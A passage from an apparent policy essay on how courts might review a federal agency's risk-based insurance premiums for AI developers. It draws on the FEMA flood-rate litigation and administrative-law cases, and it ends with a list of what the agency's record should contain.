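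The Trump administration has continued the Biden administration's defence. In late July 2026 the Justice Department filed 126 pages asking the judge to dismiss the case, and both sides were due to submit further briefs in November (Frank, 2026, *Trump administration fights Republican effort to lower flood insurance costs*). So more than three years after the states sued, no court had decided whether the model was lawful.

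Caudle and colleagues expect the states to struggle on the legal claims, because Congress called in 2012 for rates closer to the true risk and in 2014 only slowed the increases. They also think the judge will probably find that FEMA gave enough notice, since it released information while it delayed the launch. That prediction seems less secure, because releasing information is different from inviting objections and answering them.

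In its new filing, the Justice Department also points out that a review council created by President Trump endorsed the rates in May 2026. The endorsement may help politically, but a judge deciding whether FEMA reasoned properly in 2021 should give little weight to support that came five years later.

The ruling on who could sue is worrying for AI because it means courts would mostly hear complaints that premiums were too high. The three parishes qualified because they held policies whose premiums had risen, while more than 50 other local bodies had to leave the case. A developer with a bill would qualify as easily as the parishes did, but someone who feared a catastrophe would find it much harder to prove that a premium $20 million too low had injured her. A cautious agency might therefore set premiums low to avoid lawsuits.

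### What each method would leave for a judge

An event tree leaves the most detailed record, which gives the developer the most to challenge. In the blackout scenario, the agency would need to explain its estimate of two serious attempts a year and each of the four percentages that follow. It should show where each number came from, give a plausible range, and report how the premium would change across that range, but it doesn't have to prove each number. If the agency assumes a 60% failure rate because a developer refuses to let it test the safeguards, the statute should expressly allow the assumption. Otherwise the developer could cite *MetLife* and argue that the agency had assumed the failure rate when it needed to make a finding.

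The agency should write its explanation before it sends any bills. In the flood case, *Declaration of David I. Maurstad* (2023) described the flood programme and its rating method to the court in 105 pages, about two years after the new rates began. A late explanation can help a judge understand a model, but it can't repair a decision that had no adequate reasons when FEMA made it.

A panel leaves a good record if each expert submits a private estimate with written reasons and the agency combines the estimates using a published formula. The agency would still have to defend its choice of average. For the four imaginary experts, the arithmetic mean gives a pure premium of $110 million and the median gives $65 million, so an agency that used the median would have to explain why it chose the figure that is $45 million lower.

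Federal law also requires advisory committees to have balanced membership and, with exceptions, to hold open meetings and publish their records. These rules may not apply to experts who give only individual advice, which is another reason to collect experts' answers privately rather than have them negotiate a consensus. Even if the rules don't apply, an agency that drew its panel mostly from one side of the AI debate would have trouble showing that it had considered the other side's evidence.

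A market records each trade precisely, but not the reasons for it. If the price rises from 0.5% to 1%, the agency cannot tell a judge whether traders learned something, wanted insurance, or were trying to hurt the developer. Using the price only to start a review is much easier to defend, because the agency then has to find its own reasons before it changes the premium.

An audit score would probably cause the most disputes, since it can make one developer pay more than a rival with a similar model. Another team should be able to repeat the audit using the auditors' logs, the exact model version they tested and the score for each item. Judgements about management are harder to document. An auditor who adds a surcharge for "weak safety culture" should be able to point to particular events, such as a release that went ahead after engineers reported a failed test.

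### Evidence the developer cannot see

A developer may ask for evidence that the agency has good reason to withhold, such as a rival's incident reports, unused test questions or classified research on pathogens. To protect trade secrets, a judge can let the developer's outside lawyers and experts examine the material under an order that forbids them to share it with the developer. The agency can disclose test questions after it stops using them and keep unused ones secret.

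Classified evidence is more difficult. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farms near a naval site. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing its property, but not to see the classified evidence. An AI developer could probably expect similar treatment.

The agency can make secret evidence less contentious by calculating the premium with and without it. If classified tests are the only basis for the pathogen scenario's 0.12%, $12 million of the $50 million pure premium depends on them. The developer can contest the other $38 million in the ordinary way, while the judge privately examines the evidence for the $12 million. The agency's contracts with private modelling firms should also allow a judge to inspect evidence privately.

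### Whether courts would favour simple formulas

All this could push an agency towards a formula based on training compute, even if expert judgement would be more accurate. A formula takes a few pages to explain, treats every developer alike and leaves no expert to cross-examine. In the pipeline case, about a third of commenters on the next year's fees objected to charging by the mile and said that the volume carried would reflect usage better. The Secretary kept mileage, partly because it was easier to administer. The operator did not challenge that choice, but it shows that ease of administration can influence which measure an agency uses.

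A premium formula is easiest to defend in court if Congress wrote it, because the *State Farm* test does not apply to Congress. An agency that writes its own formula has to justify it. If the formula ignores protection against theft, a developer that has spent $100 million on such protection can argue that the agency overlooked an important aspect of the problem.

An agency's judgement can also survive judicial review. *Baltimore Gas* suggests that judges care less about whether a prediction is right than about whether the agency admitted its doubts and explained its choice. A sensible compromise would be for Congress to set a simple base rate and let the agency adjust it within limits, using the event tree, the panel and the audits. The agency would need detailed reasons only for the adjustment. The limits would have to be wide, because narrow ones could leave the riskiest developers paying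 far too little, as the 25% cap on rating schedules can.

### If the developer wins

A court that finds a flaw can cancel the premium or leave it in place while the agency corrects the flaw. The federal appeals court in Washington often bases this choice on *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), a case about fees that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charged the companies it regulated. The Commission had not properly explained how it divided its costs among them. The court left the fees in place, partly because the Commission might never have recovered the money if it had been forced to refund the fees.

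Courts in the Fifth Circuit are more willing to cancel rules. Legal 500's *Louisiana District Court Vacates Nationwide Environmental Justice Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana cancelled certain civil rights regulations nationwide, relying on a 2024 Fifth Circuit decision that does not let courts leave a rule in place when its defect cannot be cured. An agency could cure a missing explanation for a panel's weights, but not a lack of authority to charge the premium. Congress could avoid a contest over where to sue by sending every challenge to the Washington court.

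By the time a court cancelled a premium, the developer would already have had the cover. After three years of litigation over an annual premium of $50 million, a full refund would be $150 million, and the public would have carried the risk without being paid. The act should specify a fallback, such as a fixed charge per unit of training compute, that applies whenever a court cancels the risk-based premium. The developer would then get back only the difference between the two, with interest. The agency would also need to keep the fallback system running, which FEMA did not do with its old system.

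### What the record should contain

Before it sends the bill, the agency should have a dated file with:

- the statutory basis for each part of the premium, including any load
- the proposed method, the comments on it and the agency's answers
- the source and plausible range of every number in the event tree, and its effect on the premium
- each panellist's estimates, reasons and financial interests, and the rule for combining the estimates
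- any market price the agency considered, and its checks for manipulation
- the audit logs and scores, the preserved model version and the developer's reply
- the alternatives the agency rejected, including a simple formula, and why
- a public summary of the secret evidence, and the premium without it
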